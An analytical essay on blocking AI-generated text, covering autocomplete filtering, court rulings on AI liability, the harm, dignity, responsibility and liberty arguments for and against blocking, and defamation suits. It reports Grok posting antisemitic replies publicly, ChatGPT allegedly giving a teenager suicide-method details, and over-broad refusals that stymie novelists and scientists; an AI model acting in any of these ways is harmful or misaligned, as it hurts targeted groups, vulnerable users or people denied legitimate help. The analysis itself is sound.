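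Google's rules also forbid search suggestions that someone could read as a position for or against a political figure or party, or as a claim about the integrity of an election. They forbid disparaging suggestions about named individuals, unsupported accusations of serious wrongdoing and potentially dangerous health claims. They also ban hate, harassment, sexual content and violence, though Google may make exceptions for artistic, educational or historical material.

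Search engines have not always filtered suggestions consistently. SBS's *What words do Google censor?* recounts that in 2013 the researcher Nicholas Diakopoulos tested 110 sexual terms and found that Bing offered no suggestions for "homosexual". Microsoft explained that apparently harmless searches can lead to adult content. Google suppressed all suggestions for "dick", while Bing kept clean ones such as "dick's sporting goods".

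In December 2016 the journalist Carole Cadwalladr reported that Google suggested "are jews evil", and Google removed it. Five months later, Raicu found in *Autocompleted* that Google gave four suggestions each for "are jews" and "are zoroastrians", none of them insults, but no suggestions for "are christians". The difference may have been an accident of filtering, but it still meant the search engine helped people ask about some religions and not others. A lawsuit over a particular suggestion would not settle whether that difference was fair.

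### Whether the user can simply type the rest

Google's main defence of suppressing search suggestions is that predictions are not search results and "don't limit what you can search for" (Google, 2016). Google later admitted that its caution about names removes some harmless suggestions, but considered this acceptable because people can finish typing the query themselves.

The defence works well for people who already know what they want to search for. Without the suggestion, someone searching for "muslims are parasites" has to type nine more letters but gets the same results.

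Miller and Record also reject the charge of censorship. They distinguish between finding information one is looking for and learning that it exists without having asked. In 2012 Bettina Wulff, the wife of a former German president, sued Google because it suggested words such as "prostitute" and "escort" after her name. Anyone looking up her biography would have encountered the rumour. Miller and Record cite psychological research suggesting that people can forget that a claim came from an unreliable source and later give it more weight.

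The defence that a missing suggestion only means a few more keystrokes is weaker for people who don't know what to type. Miller and Record cite research in which suggestions helped dyslexic users search as effectively as other users. They also warn that someone who sees no suggestions may conclude there is nothing to find.

For a chatbot, the strength of the defence depends on the request. A user who asks it to complete "Muslims are" with an insult can easily supply one. A novelist who wants a 600-word speech for a racist villain could write it, but that might take an evening. A virologist who asks for a laboratory method she doesn't know cannot type the answer herself. She may find it in a journal or get it from another model, but this is much less convenient than finishing a search query.

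The usual reason for suppressing search suggestions is that they can expose people to hate they were not looking for. This reason applies less well to chatbots, because a user who requests a hateful sentence expects one. The provider needs another reason to block the sentence, such as what the user might do with it.

The concern about unwanted exposure does apply if a student asks for the history of a local mosque and the chatbot calls its worshippers parasites. A filter has to check the prompt as well as the reply to distinguish this from a case in which the user asked for the insult.

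### Who answers for a suggestion

In May 2010, Google suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" to people who typed the name of the chairman of a German company that sold food supplements and cosmetics online. He and the company sued, arguing that he had no connection to Scientology and was not under investigation for fraud. Two courts in Cologne ruled for Google. The higher court reasoned that the suggestions meant only that other people had searched for these combinations, or that the words appeared in linked pages.

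The German Federal Court of Justice disagreed on 14 May 2013. It held that the suggestions expressed a factual connection between the chairman and the two words. If that connection was false, the suggestions violated his *right of personality*, which in German law protects a person's reputation and control over how they present themselves. The court also treated the suggestions as Google's own content because Google's software had processed users' searches and offered the results to other people.

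However, the court did not require Google to check every suggestion in advance. Google became responsible only when it learned of a violation, and then had to prevent the same violation in future. The case returned to Cologne, where in 2014 the chairman won over the suggestion "Scientology", which Google had initially refused to remove. He lost over "fraud", which Google had removed at once, and received no compensation.

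Some legal scholars thought this inconsistent, because German courts had applied the same complaint-based rule to companies hosting other people's posts. If the suggestions were Google's own content, it was unclear why Google should be liable for them only after a complaint. The rule is a sensible compromise because nobody could review every possible suggestion, but it also encourages Google to remove any suggestion that draws a complaint, whether or not it is true.

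On 28 May 2026, a Munich court took a stricter approach to generated text, holding Google directly liable for an AI-generated summary (LG München I, 2026). According to UTS (2026), Google's autocomplete suggested adding "scam" to the names of two publishers, and the summary then falsely linked them to scams. The court treated the summary as Google's own content and refused to apply the legal protections that normally cover hosts and search engines.

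Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) reports that the summary confused the publishers with other companies and made connections that were not in any of the linked sources. Google argued that users could check the answer, but the court did not accept that checking was their responsibility. The ruling is a temporary injunction, and Google plans to appeal. The publishers had complained before suing, so Google might also have been liable under the 2013 approach.

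Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. The theory matters for chatbots because they also compose answers instead of listing other people's searches. The law firm SKW Schwarz explains that if a court treats such an answer as the provider's own statement, the provider is in principle liable as if it had written the text.

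AI companies sometimes describe their products differently. Boyd (2026), in *Is AI Responsible for Misleading Us?*, notes that Google told a Munich court its AI merely passed on other people's information. Character Technologies, facing an American lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, argued that its chatbot's output was protected speech. The first description makes an AI company resemble a search engine, and the second a publisher.

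### Keyboards, email and code

A keyboard or email suggestion becomes part of a message the user sends under their own name. In January 2018, a Google researcher typed "I am meeting an investor next week" in Gmail, and a feature called Smart Compose suggested "Do you want to meet him?", though the investor could equally have been a woman. In November, Paresh Dave reported for Reuters that Google had tried several corrections before stopping Smart Compose from suggesting gendered pronouns at all. Google said the ban affected fewer than 1% of the feature's predictions.

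The user loses very little when Gmail does not suggest a gendered pronoun, because they know which one is right and typing "him" or "her" takes three letters. A wrong pronoun could embarrass the sender and offend the recipient, who might not know that software had suggested it. Google's defence of suppressing search suggestions is even stronger for Gmail.

Spelling correction is different because the user may not know the correct spelling. In 2013 *The Daily Beast* found that iPhones recognized words such as "abortion" and "rape" when users spelled them correctly, but did not offer them as corrections for slight misspellings. Someone who could not spell "abortion" therefore lost the help the feature was meant to provide. Apple's keyboard also went further than withholding suggestions, and was notorious for replacing a common swear word that users had typed with "ducking". In 2023 Apple announced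 that the keyboard would learn when users wanted the swear word.

Suggestions can influence opinions as well as wording. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media was good for society. Participants who used a writing assistant that favoured one side were more likely to argue for that side, and their answers to a later survey also shifted towards it. A keyboard that offered "parasites" after "Muslims are" could therefore influence the views of users who had not intended to write the word. Users can still type a word that the keyboard doesn't suggest, but deleting it from their message would interfere with what they had chosen to write.

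Code completion began with similarly small suggestions. GitHub's Copilot came with a coded list of 1,170 blocked words, most of which Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, deciphered in 2021. The list included ordinary words such as "Israel" and "Palestine" as well as slurs. GitHub also used it to block copied code, adding "q rsqrt", the name of a famous routine from the video game *Quake III Arena*, after a programmer showed that Copilot could reproduce the routine.

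A programmer building a filter for online comments might want "Muslims are parasites" as a test case. If Copilot withholds it, she can type the sentence herself, but writing 5,000 varied examples by hand would take her days. Coding assistants now write whole programs, so the user's ability to type blocked text herself is a much weaker defence of filtering than it was when they mainly finished lines.

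Programmers usually remain responsible for the code they publish, but the provider may share some of the risk. In 2023 Microsoft promised to defend paying customers against copyright claims over Copilot's output if they used its built-in safeguards. A customer who switched off the filter that blocks copied code could lose that protection.

### Social media posts

When a social network removes a post that says "Muslims are parasites", it stops a person from addressing an audience. The author can appeal or post the sentence elsewhere, but may lose the followers they wanted to reach. When a chatbot withholds the same sentence, the user loses help with writing, but the chatbot doesn't stop them from publishing words they have already written. Losing that help may still matter a great deal to a novelist or a historian.

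The possible harm also occurs at different times. A public post can insult Muslims as soon as they read it, while a private chatbot reply at first reaches only the person who requested it and may go no further. If that person posts it on a social network, the network can still stop it, but there is no second check if they print it and put it through a neighbour's door.

Social networks can rely partly on readers to report hateful posts. A chatbot user who asks for hateful text is unlikely to report receiving it, so the provider depends more on automatic checks. To keep the text from the user, those checks must work before or during delivery, whereas a social network can remove a post hours later and still protect people who have not seen it.

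The European Union's Digital Services Act generally requires a platform that removes a user's post to give the user a reason, and most platforms must also offer a way to complain. These rules concern information that users provide. They do not fit a blocked chatbot reply well, because the user provided only the question and the model generated the reply.

Urman, Hannak and Makhortykh (2024) note that research on moderation focuses mainly on social media, although search engines also moderate content and disclose little about how they do it. In *Users’ Perspectives on Content Moderation of Web Search Autocomplete Suggestions*, Jhaver describes interviews with 20 regular search users, who expected more moderation from search engines than from social networks. This fits their greater trust in search engines, since a false suggestion does more harm if people believe it.

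The participants broadly agreed that search companies should remove clearly inappropriate suggestions, such as those leading to illegal content. They found borderline cases harder because they wanted both reliable information and a range of opinions. All of them thought the buttons for reporting suggestions were too difficult to find. They also wanted companies to explain their decisions about reported suggestions, and many asked for personal controls such as word filters.

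Twenty interviews cannot establish how common these opinions are. But personal controls seem well suited to search suggestions, because one user can hide a word without affecting anyone else. They would solve less on a social network, where a post hidden from one reader stays visible to others. In a private chatbot, they could protect users from unwanted insults but could not address the risk that a user wants to send the insults to someone else.

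### Chatbots that post in public

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, can reply to posts on the social network X. When one user summons it, anyone on the site can read the answer. On 8 July 2025 Grok posted a series of antisemitic replies. It praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were especially likely to be involved in anti-white activism.

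xAI deleted many of the posts and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text on X. The company announced that it had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". This suggests that its earlier checks on public replies were either missing or inadequate. Deletion afterwards could not help people who had already read the posts or stop others from sharing screenshots.

On 12 July xAI apologized and blamed a change to the software around the model. For about 16 hours, the change had given Grok instructions to be blunt, match the tone of the posts it was answering and reply like a human. xAI said these instructions had made Grok repeat extremist views from other users' posts. Musk had earlier said that Grok complied too readily with users' prompts. The incident therefore combined a weakness of search suggestions, which can repeat the worst of what people type, with the large audience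 of a social network.

If xAI's chatbot Grok had answered "Muslims are parasites" in a private conversation, only the person asking would have seen it at first. On X, the same reply would reach Muslims who had asked nothing, and it would appear under Grok's account. The person who provoked it might share the blame, but would not have written it or controlled the checks on it.

In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued an injunction against xAI after its chatbot Grok wrongly claimed on X that taxpayers funded Campact, a campaign group. The court treated the claim as xAI's own statement because it appeared on Grok's account. Defamation and hate speech raise different legal questions, but the ruling makes it harder for a provider to present a chatbot's public post as merely a user's.

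The provider should also set a lower filter threshold when the audience is larger, because under the rule described earlier, the threshold should fall as a miss becomes more harmful. Suppose a hateful reply harms each reader as much as a wrong block harms the person who asked. The threshold would then be 0.5 for a private reply with one reader and 0.01 for a public reply with 99 readers.

In practice, harm will not increase in exact proportion to the number of readers, and a requester who wanted the insult may not be harmed by reading it. Even so, a provider has good reason to filter public replies more strictly than private ones. When the filter is unsure about a public reply, the provider could send it privately to the person who asked.

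## Reasons for blocking and the objections to them

People give several reasons for blocking text. One is harm, and a hateful reply does more harm when it reaches a large audience. Others are that hate wrongs the people it targets, that a provider is responsible for what its model writes, and that readers sometimes need protection. An objection that defeats one of these reasons may not affect the others.

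### Harm to other people

The harm argument has three premises:

1. The completion makes serious harm to other people more likely.
2. Blocking it makes that harm less likely.
3. The harm prevented outweighs the cost of the block.

Most of the rules that OpenAI lets nobody override rest on this argument. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), these rules mainly forbid conduct that could contribute to catastrophe or direct physical harm, or that breaks the law. OpenAI expects AI to become something like basic internet infrastructure, so it wants to limit intellectual freedom only where it considers that necessary.

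One objection to the claim that a completion makes harm more likely is that a text does nothing until a reader chooses to act on it. If someone follows a recipe for poison and kills with it, that person is to blame. But two people can share the blame. A shopkeeper who sells rat poison to a man who has just said he will kill his wife is also at fault, even though the man could still change his mind. A chatbot provider seldom has such clear warning because, as OpenAI notes, a model rarely has information about a user's intent or what will happen to the text afterwards. The provider is more like a shopkeeper who sells to thousands of strangers, knows that a few of them mean harm, and has to decide whether to stock the product.

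Providers do not apply the harm argument consistently. OpenAI wants its models to help a user write a business plan for a tobacco company without first asking for an ethical justification. The World Health Organization estimates that tobacco kills more than seven million people a year, so the plan would be a strong candidate for blocking if only deaths counted. OpenAI must be relying on something else, perhaps that tobacco is legal, that smokers choose to smoke, or that one more business plan makes little difference. A racist joke is also legal in the United States, and one more also makes little difference, but the people it targets have not chosen to be targeted.

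The usual objection to the claim that blocking reduces harm is that the text is available elsewhere. If a library book contains the same instructions, a block may only send the user to the library. Whether blocking reduces harm therefore depends on the *counterfactual* difference, which is how much more likely the harm is with the completion than without it.

Anthropic answers this objection for its most capable models by saying that Fable 5 could give a malicious user "capabilities they could not find anywhere else". This is the right kind of answer, although it rests on the company's own assessments. The fallback arrangement also fits this answer, because a user whose biology question goes to Opus 5 still gets whatever Opus 5 can offer and loses only what Fable 5 could add.

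A small obstacle can prevent harm even when the same thing is easy to get elsewhere. In 1998 the United Kingdom limited the size of the packs in which shops could sell the painkiller paracetamol. Anyone could get round the limit by visiting a second shop. Keith Hawton and colleagues estimated in *Long Term Effect of Reduced Pack Sizes of Paracetamol on Poisoning Deaths and Liver Transplant Activity* (2013) that deaths from paracetamol poisoning over the next 11 years were 43% lower than expected from the earlier trend. Many of these deaths follow a sudden impulse, which may pass before the person reaches the second shop. Someone who has spent months planning an attack is less likely to give up because a chatbot declined to help. Inconvenience is therefore a good reason for blocks that interrupt impulsive acts, but to stop a patient attacker, the provider has to withhold something the attacker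 cannot get elsewhere.

One objection to blocking is that it mostly affects innocent people, since they make up the majority of those who ask about dangerous subjects. Anthropic conceded this when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, but defended the block by pointing to the size of the possible catastrophe. Whether that defence works depends on how large and how likely the catastrophe is, how much the block reduces the risk, and how many harmless questions it stops.

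### Rare catastrophes and common small harms

The earlier rule for setting a threshold can be extended to a whole class of requests. Suppose a provider receives *n* of them and a share *m* come from people who mean harm. Let *d* be the amount by which a completion raises such a person's chance of success, *H* the harm if they succeed, and *c* the cost of a block to an innocent user. Blocking all the requests is worthwhile if:

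*n* × *m* × *d* × *H* > *n* × (1 − *m*) × *c*

The objection that most users are innocent is a claim that *m* is small, and the objection that the text is available elsewhere is a claim that *d* is small. Neither is enough by itself to show that blocking is unjustified, because *H* can be very large.

Suppose a model receives a million questions about growing a pathogen, one of them from an attacker. Answering would raise the attacker's chance of success by 1 in 1,000, and a successful attack would kill 10,000 people, so the expected toll is ten deaths. If the victims would each have lived another 40 years, that is about 3.5 million hours of life. If blocking wastes an hour of each innocent user's time, the total loss is about a million hours, so blocking is worthwhile. But if a textbook would have given the attacker most of the same help, the answer might raise the chance of success by only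 1 in 10,000. The expected loss of life would then be about 350,000 hours, and blocking would do more harm than good.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones to within a factor of ten. An hour per user may also be far too low if some of the blocked scientists were working on a vaccine. The inequality is more useful for showing what people disagree about than for settling whether to block.

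It can also justify too much. If an attack could kill a billion people, a *d* of 1 in 100 million would produce the same ten expected deaths, and someone could use a probability that small to argue for blocking school biology. A provider that appeals to catastrophe therefore needs evidence that its model makes an appreciable difference, such as a test comparing what people can do with and without it. Such evidence is plausible for help with designing a virus, but very hard to imagine for an explanation of how cells divide. Anthropic's decision in August 2026 to stop blocking most elementary questions makes sense for this reason.

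The calculation looks different for common, minor harms. Suppose a million people ask for a cruel message and 100,000 of them send it to somebody. Most people can write such a message without help. If 95% of the senders would otherwise have written something equally unpleasant, blocking all the requests prevents 5,000 messages. It also frustrates 900,000 people who wanted a joke, a scene in a play or an example for a lesson on bullying, which is 180 people for every message prevented.

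The argument that blocking prevents harm only weakly supports filters against ordinary insults. It is stronger when the model supplies a skill the user lacks. For example, a swindler who speaks no Norwegian cannot write a convincing letter from a Norwegian bank, so a model that writes one makes the fraud possible.

### The wrong to the targets of hate

Some people who accept all this would still block "Muslims are parasites", because they think that hateful text does more than cause individual injuries. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron gives the best-known version of this view in *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012). He was defending laws against hate speech, not chatbot filters, but his argument can be adapted:

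1. Everyone is entitled to the assurance that others will treat them as a member of society in good standing.
2. Public hate speech weakens that assurance for the groups it targets.
3. Those who could prevent it therefore have a reason to do so.

Waldron describes a Muslim father in New Jersey walking with his two children when they come across a poster attacking Muslims. Its message to the family is that they cannot count on decent treatment from their neighbours, and its message to people who hate Muslims is that they have company. Waldron is concerned with the family's standing, not their feelings, and he thinks the law should not protect people from offence, however painful. He wants to protect the assurance of decent treatment, which, like clean air, many people maintain through small contributions and many small acts can spoil.

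Someone could accept the entitlement and still doubt that it requires an absence of hateful posters, because equal votes, fair employers and a reliable police force may be enough assurance. Waldron's best reply is that people in good standing can do ordinary things, such as take a walk, without having to keep checking whether their rights still hold.

The claim that hate speech weakens this assurance is harder to defend because it is about cause and effect. The United States permits most hate speech and Germany bans much of it, but the two countries differ in so many other ways that comparing them proves little. Defenders can fairly reply that gradual damage is always hard to measure, but this also makes it hard to say how much damage any particular filter prevents.

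The argument has a more obvious weakness when applied to chatbots, because a private chat has no public audience. Waldron was mainly concerned with lasting, visible expressions of hate, and no Muslim family loses any assurance when a user asks for an insult, reads it and closes the window.

The reply is that users can post generated text outside the chat in bulk. If a bigot pastes one slogan a thousand times, a social network can detect the copies, and readers can see that they come from one obsessive. But a model can write a thousand different posts, in the voices of a nurse, a retired soldier and a worried mother. A person taking ten minutes over each would need about 167 hours to do the same. Such posts falsely suggest that many neighbours share the hatred, which is what Waldron feared from the poster. This is a good argument against supplying hateful posts by the thousand, but a much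 weaker one against supplying a single post.

Another possible reply is that the public would know that a famous company's chatbot will call Muslims parasites, and Muslims might reasonably resent that. But if people know that the chatbot writes whatever its users tell it to, they learn very little about what the company, or anyone else, thinks of Muslims.

### The provider's responsibility

The remaining moral argument against writing hateful text does not depend on its effects:

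1. Whoever writes a hateful text answers for it, even if someone else ordered it.
2. When a chatbot generates such a text, the provider has in effect written it.
3. The provider therefore answers for the text and has a reason to withhold it.

A provider may have reason to block text even if the user could get it elsewhere. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who could take a job researching chemical and biological weapons. If George refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job. Williams thought George could still have good reason to refuse, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. A provider can likewise refuse to write racist pamphlets without claiming that this will reduce their number.

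Someone can be answerable for a text without having done anything wrong. A novelist who writes a racist villain is answerable for the villain's speech, but can usually justify it easily by pointing to the novel. An interpreter who translates a racist politician has an equally good justification. A provider likewise needs a justification for generating hateful text, and often has one.

The claim that the provider has written the text is more controversial. It depends on who chooses the words. Microsoft does not answer for a pamphlet typed in Word, where the user chooses every word. When someone types a ten-word request into a chatbot and receives 600 words, the user has chosen the subject and the attitude, but the arguments, images and phrasing come from a model that the provider trained. The company's ability to intervene does not by itself distinguish the two cases, since a word processor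 could also check text against a blocklist, and normally nobody at the company has read the text in either case.

This difference is a matter of degree. If the user pastes in a pamphlet and asks the model to correct the commas, the model is doing roughly what a spelling checker does. If the user asks for "something that will make people hate Muslims" and the model devises the argument, it is more like a hired propagandist. The provider's responsibility grows with the model's contribution. This is a better justification for OpenAI's allowance for reworking the user's own text than the argument that such help adds little risk.

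Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, defend provider responsibility by distinguishing carriers from publishers. A telephone company carries whatever its customers say and is not responsible for it, whereas a newspaper is responsible because it chooses its words. They argue that an AI system that rewrites other people's material acts like the newspaper, and that the law should treat it as an agent of whoever deploys it. In their view, a company that would be liable for errors by human writers it hired should not escape liability by replacing them with software. They cite Air Canada, whose chatbot promised a customer a discount. The airline argued unsuccessfully that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

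This argument is convincing for the cases it covers, in which a company presents information and a reader relies on it. It applies less well to hateful text that a user requested. Air Canada's customer took the chatbot's statement as the airline's word, but a novelist who asks for a racist speech does not take it as OpenAI's opinion. A provider can thus be responsible either for vouching for a statement or for helping with a project, and its responsibility for helping depends largely on what the project is.

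### Protecting the reader

A provider can also block text to protect the person who would read it. To justify this, it has to claim that the text would harm the reader, that the reader does not want it or cannot make a considered choice at that moment, and that withholding it leaves the reader better off.

These claims are easy to defend for abuse that the user did not ask for. They are much harder to defend for text about suicide and self-harm, because the person may want the dangerous text very much. The best argument for blocking it is that the wish is often temporary, as the fall in painkiller deaths suggests, and that the person may later be glad of the delay. An adult who is not in crisis can still raise the general objection to paternalism, that the provider has no business protecting them from their own choices.

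Even in a crisis, a block may leave the user worse off. Someone who has finally told a chatbot that they want to die and gets an error message has lost the chance to be heard as well as an answer. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that people should have easy access to trustworthy information critical to their safety, a commitment that a bare block on everything about suicide would violate. The better response is to withhold details of methods but continue the conversation and tell the person how to reach help, which a filter alone cannot do.

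In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had given him information about suicide methods over months of conversation. OpenAI acknowledged that month that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges. This supports having a check separate from the model's training. But a filter that judges one reply at a time could also fail, because a sentence that is harmless on its own may be dangerous to someone who has been talking about death for weeks.

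### The same text in different hands

Suppose a novelist and a harasser send a model the same request, for a paragraph in which a man tells his former wife that he knows when she leaves for work, and the model writes the same paragraph for both. No filter can tell the two users apart, so the provider must either serve both or refuse both.

The harm argument favours serving requests for a threatening message to a woman, because novelists and other innocent users probably outnumber harassers, and a harasser hardly needs help to write a threat. The dignity argument does not apply, because the message attacks no group. Under the responsibility argument, the provider resembles a ghostwriter who has no reason to suspect the client. The assessment changes if the request includes the woman's full name and street, or if the user says he will send the message tonight. A novel does not need a real address,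 so a filter that looks for one would stop some harassers with little effect on fiction.

The arguments for blocking hate speech and weapons instructions differ because the harm from hate speech depends much more on the number of copies. A single hateful paragraph in a private chat does almost no harm to anyone's public standing, but a million varied copies might do a great deal. One copy of instructions for a biological weapon is dangerous enough in the wrong hands, and the next million add comparatively little. A filter for weapons instructions therefore has to catch nearly every one, while a filter for hate speech can miss some, especially if the provider also watches for accounts that request hundreds of variations. The number of requests is better evidence of a user's plans than the wording of any one paragraph, although a determined propagandist can spread the requests over many accounts.

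The third comparison is between a model the provider runs and one the user has downloaded. A provider can filter every reply from a model it hosts. Users who download a model can delete any filter that came with it, and the company that made it does not see what it writes. For each text, that company is in much the same position as the maker of a word processor. Its responsibility lies mostly in the earlier decision to release the model, which it cannot reverse.

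Downloadable models also affect what blocking can achieve on hosted models. A hosted chatbot's refusal to write racist pamphlets prevents few of them if a free model will write them on a laptop, so the chatbot's provider has to rely on the responsibility argument. Blocking help with designing a virus may prevent a catastrophe if no downloadable model can give that help. The harm argument for a particular block can therefore stop applying when a downloadable model acquires the same ability.

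### Defamation suits and the provider's own interest

Providers also block text to protect themselves. The 2025 *Model Spec* listed protecting OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm" among the company's goals. Defamation is the clearest legal risk, because chatbots invent damaging claims about real people.

In the United States, Section 230, a 1996 law, protects internet companies from liability for information that someone else provides. It probably does not cover a sentence that the company's own model composed. *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a Hoover Institution discussion with the law professor Eugene Volokh, explains why the law offers no protection for AI-generated content. Without that protection, ordinary defamation law applies.

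The first major American ruling went OpenAI's way. The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving a gun rights group, and it falsely answered that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling the group's money. Walters sued. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on three separate grounds, as *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, explains:

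- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. He had seen repeated warnings about errors, knew that ChatGPT invented things, and recognized the mistake within 90 minutes.
- Walters had not shown fault. The court held that releasing a model that is known to make mistakes is not negligent in itself, because that rule would make OpenAI liable however careful it was.
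- Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damages.

A claimant who suffered a real loss because a reader believed the statement would be in a much stronger position. In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) adds that warnings may carry less weight as people come to trust chatbots more. She expects a claim like Walters's would also struggle in England, where claimants must show serious harm to their reputation. This is difficult if the only reader did not believe the statement.

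Later American claimants have tried to supply what Walters lacked. The solar contractor Wolf River Electric sued Google in March 2025. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, customers cancelled contracts after reading in Google search results the false claim that the company had settled a case with the state attorney general.

The activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's chatbots falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes, and he bases his case on warnings he gave the company. His lawsuit lists 22 statements from August to October 2025, all made after he had sent two written complaints to Google's legal department. On 24 July 2026, the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). As a public figure, Starbuck must prove "actual malice", which means that Google knew the statements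 were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. The judge held that ignoring his complaints could be evidence of this. She also found the Walters case different because the Georgia court had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, including evidence about the warnings.

The ruling does not find Google liable. Delaware courts ask only whether the claimant could possibly win at this stage, and on that basis the judge accepted allegations including that the false statements had reached 2,843,917 people, a figure Starbuck got from Google's chatbot. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that he had earlier dropped a similar suit against Meta.

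In May 2026, a Munich court held Google liable for an AI summary that linked two publishers to scams, for reasons that could apply to many chatbots. Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment* (2026) explains that search engines enjoy lenient rules because the internet would be unusable without them and they cannot investigate every site they list. According to the judgment, AI summaries are not essential in this way, and Google can compare them with the pages they draw on. The court also worried that victims would have no remedy, because they could not sue the linked sites, none of which had made the false statement.

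The law is not settled in Germany either. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* reports that a Berlin court took the opposite view in early June, though that case apparently concerned trademarks, not reputation. Vetrugno lists rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that are in line with Munich's. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which could settle the question nationwide.

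Strict liability for errors would affect a very large number of answers. Schneier and Sanders combine an error rate of about 10% with five trillion Google searches a year to get 16,000 wrong summaries a second. That figure is too high because it assumes that every search produces a summary. Most errors also defame nobody. Schneier and Sanders would accept losing products whose makers cannot afford to pay for the products' mistakes.

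Liability also encourages crude remedies, such as ChatGPT's apparent block on Jonathan Turley's name. The Starbuck ruling may lead to more of them, because a company that has received a complaint is safer if its chatbot says nothing about the person who complained.

The legal risk is also one-sided. A person whom a chatbot defames can sue, while a user who fails to get a true answer about that person usually cannot. Under the earlier rule for setting a threshold, a provider that considers only its own legal costs will put the cost of a wrong block near zero and block far more than is good for its users. Legal risk gives little reason to block hate speech in the United States, however, because most of it is lawful there, so a company that blocks it needs one of the other arguments to justify doing so.

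## Censorship, paternalism and who may set the rules

Users often complain of censorship when a chatbot does not produce the text they asked for, and providers reply that a private company may choose what it writes. Both can be right, because "censorship" has more than one meaning.

### Three senses of censorship

In *state censorship*, a government forbids a text and punishes people who publish it. In Thailand, for example, insulting the king carries a prison sentence of up to 15 years. In *editorial refusal*, a private publisher declines a text that the author can still publish elsewhere. Many people would not call that censorship. In *collective exclusion*, no law forbids the text, but every major provider refuses it, so people who depend on those providers cannot get it.

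A blocked completion, like a refusal by the model itself, is normally an editorial decision. AP's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude would write a pamphlet criticizing Donald Trump or King Charles III, but not one criticizing Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader. A woman in Ohio who wants the Thai pamphlet can still write it herself without being arrested.

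If Thai officials threatened a provider into adopting such a rule, the refusal would be state censorship carried out by a private company. The US Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that American officials cannot coerce private parties into suppressing views the government dislikes.

Providers can collectively exclude a text without any agreement between them. Suppose five providers each wrongly block 10% of speeches written for racist villains. If their errors are independent, all five block the same speech only once in 100,000 times, so a novelist blocked by one can try another. If all five use the same guard model, they block the same 10%, and switching providers doesn't help her. Real providers are probably somewhere in between, since they train on similar data and fear similar lawsuits. A downloadable model is an alternative, but only for people with the equipment and skill to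 run it.

### The liberty argument

The main argument against blocking does not depend on calling it censorship:

1. Adults have a strong interest in reading, thinking and writing without supervision.
2. Language models have become an ordinary means of doing all three.
3. Anyone who controls an ordinary means of reading, thinking and writing needs strong reasons to withhold it.
4. Providers therefore need strong reasons to block completions.

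The best-known defence of the first premise is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argued that people who silence an opinion assume they cannot be wrong about it. The opinion may be true or partly true, and even a false one reminds people why they believe the opposite. Amer and colleagues similarly argue that blocking a model's output may withhold information people need to recognize a danger, find a remedy or discover that the rule itself is faulty.

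Mill's argument for free expression of opinion supports access to arguments about vaccines much better than access to a recipe for nerve gas, which is not an opinion. Mill also accepted limits on expressing opinions. He thought a newspaper should be free to say that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the law could punish someone for shouting it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house.

Supervision can discourage people even when it blocks very little. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) quotes someone who received so many unwarranted warnings from an image generator that they became afraid to try new ideas and stopped using it. In the University of Chicago's summary of the study, Gao suggests that such systems could lead people to express something other than what they originally intended.

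The second premise is more disputable. FIRE (2026), an American free speech group, calls AI "an expressive tool" whose users keep their rights to share and seek information. But a chatbot, unlike a pen, composes the sentences. Someone who asks it for a pamphlet wants something more like a ghostwriter, and nobody has a right to the services of a particular ghostwriter. The premise is most convincing when the model contributes least, for example when it translates or explains a text the user already has.

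Providers can also dispute the third premise, because declining to help with something is different from forbidding it. A Catholic printer who refuses to print a pamphlet supporting abortion does not stop anyone else from printing it, and a law that forced him to print it would restrict his liberty. OpenAI can likewise decline to write erotica without claiming that nobody should read it.

That reply is good while the user has other options, but weaker against collective exclusion. Mill worried about social pressure as well as law because he thought social pressure left people "fewer means of escape". The reply also defends only the provider's right to refuse, and a provider can have that right without having a good reason to use it. The risk of serious harm to others is a good reason for some blocks, but fear of an embarrassing news story is a poor reason to withhold a chapter from a novelist.

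### Blocking text for the user's own good

Mill held that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good, "either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". Mill exempted children and allowed for ignorance. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. If there is time, the bystander should warn him and let him decide.

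Suppose a healthy 45-year-old asks a chatbot how to fast for five days. On Mill's view, the chatbot should describe the dangers and then answer, because there is time to warn him. A filter that stops the whole reply treats him as if he could not understand the warning. The provider is not using force against him, since he can still fast and look for advice elsewhere. But if it blocks the reply only because he might make a bad choice, it is still substituting its judgment for his. A block is easier to justify if he seems to be in a mental health crisis or is actually 15.

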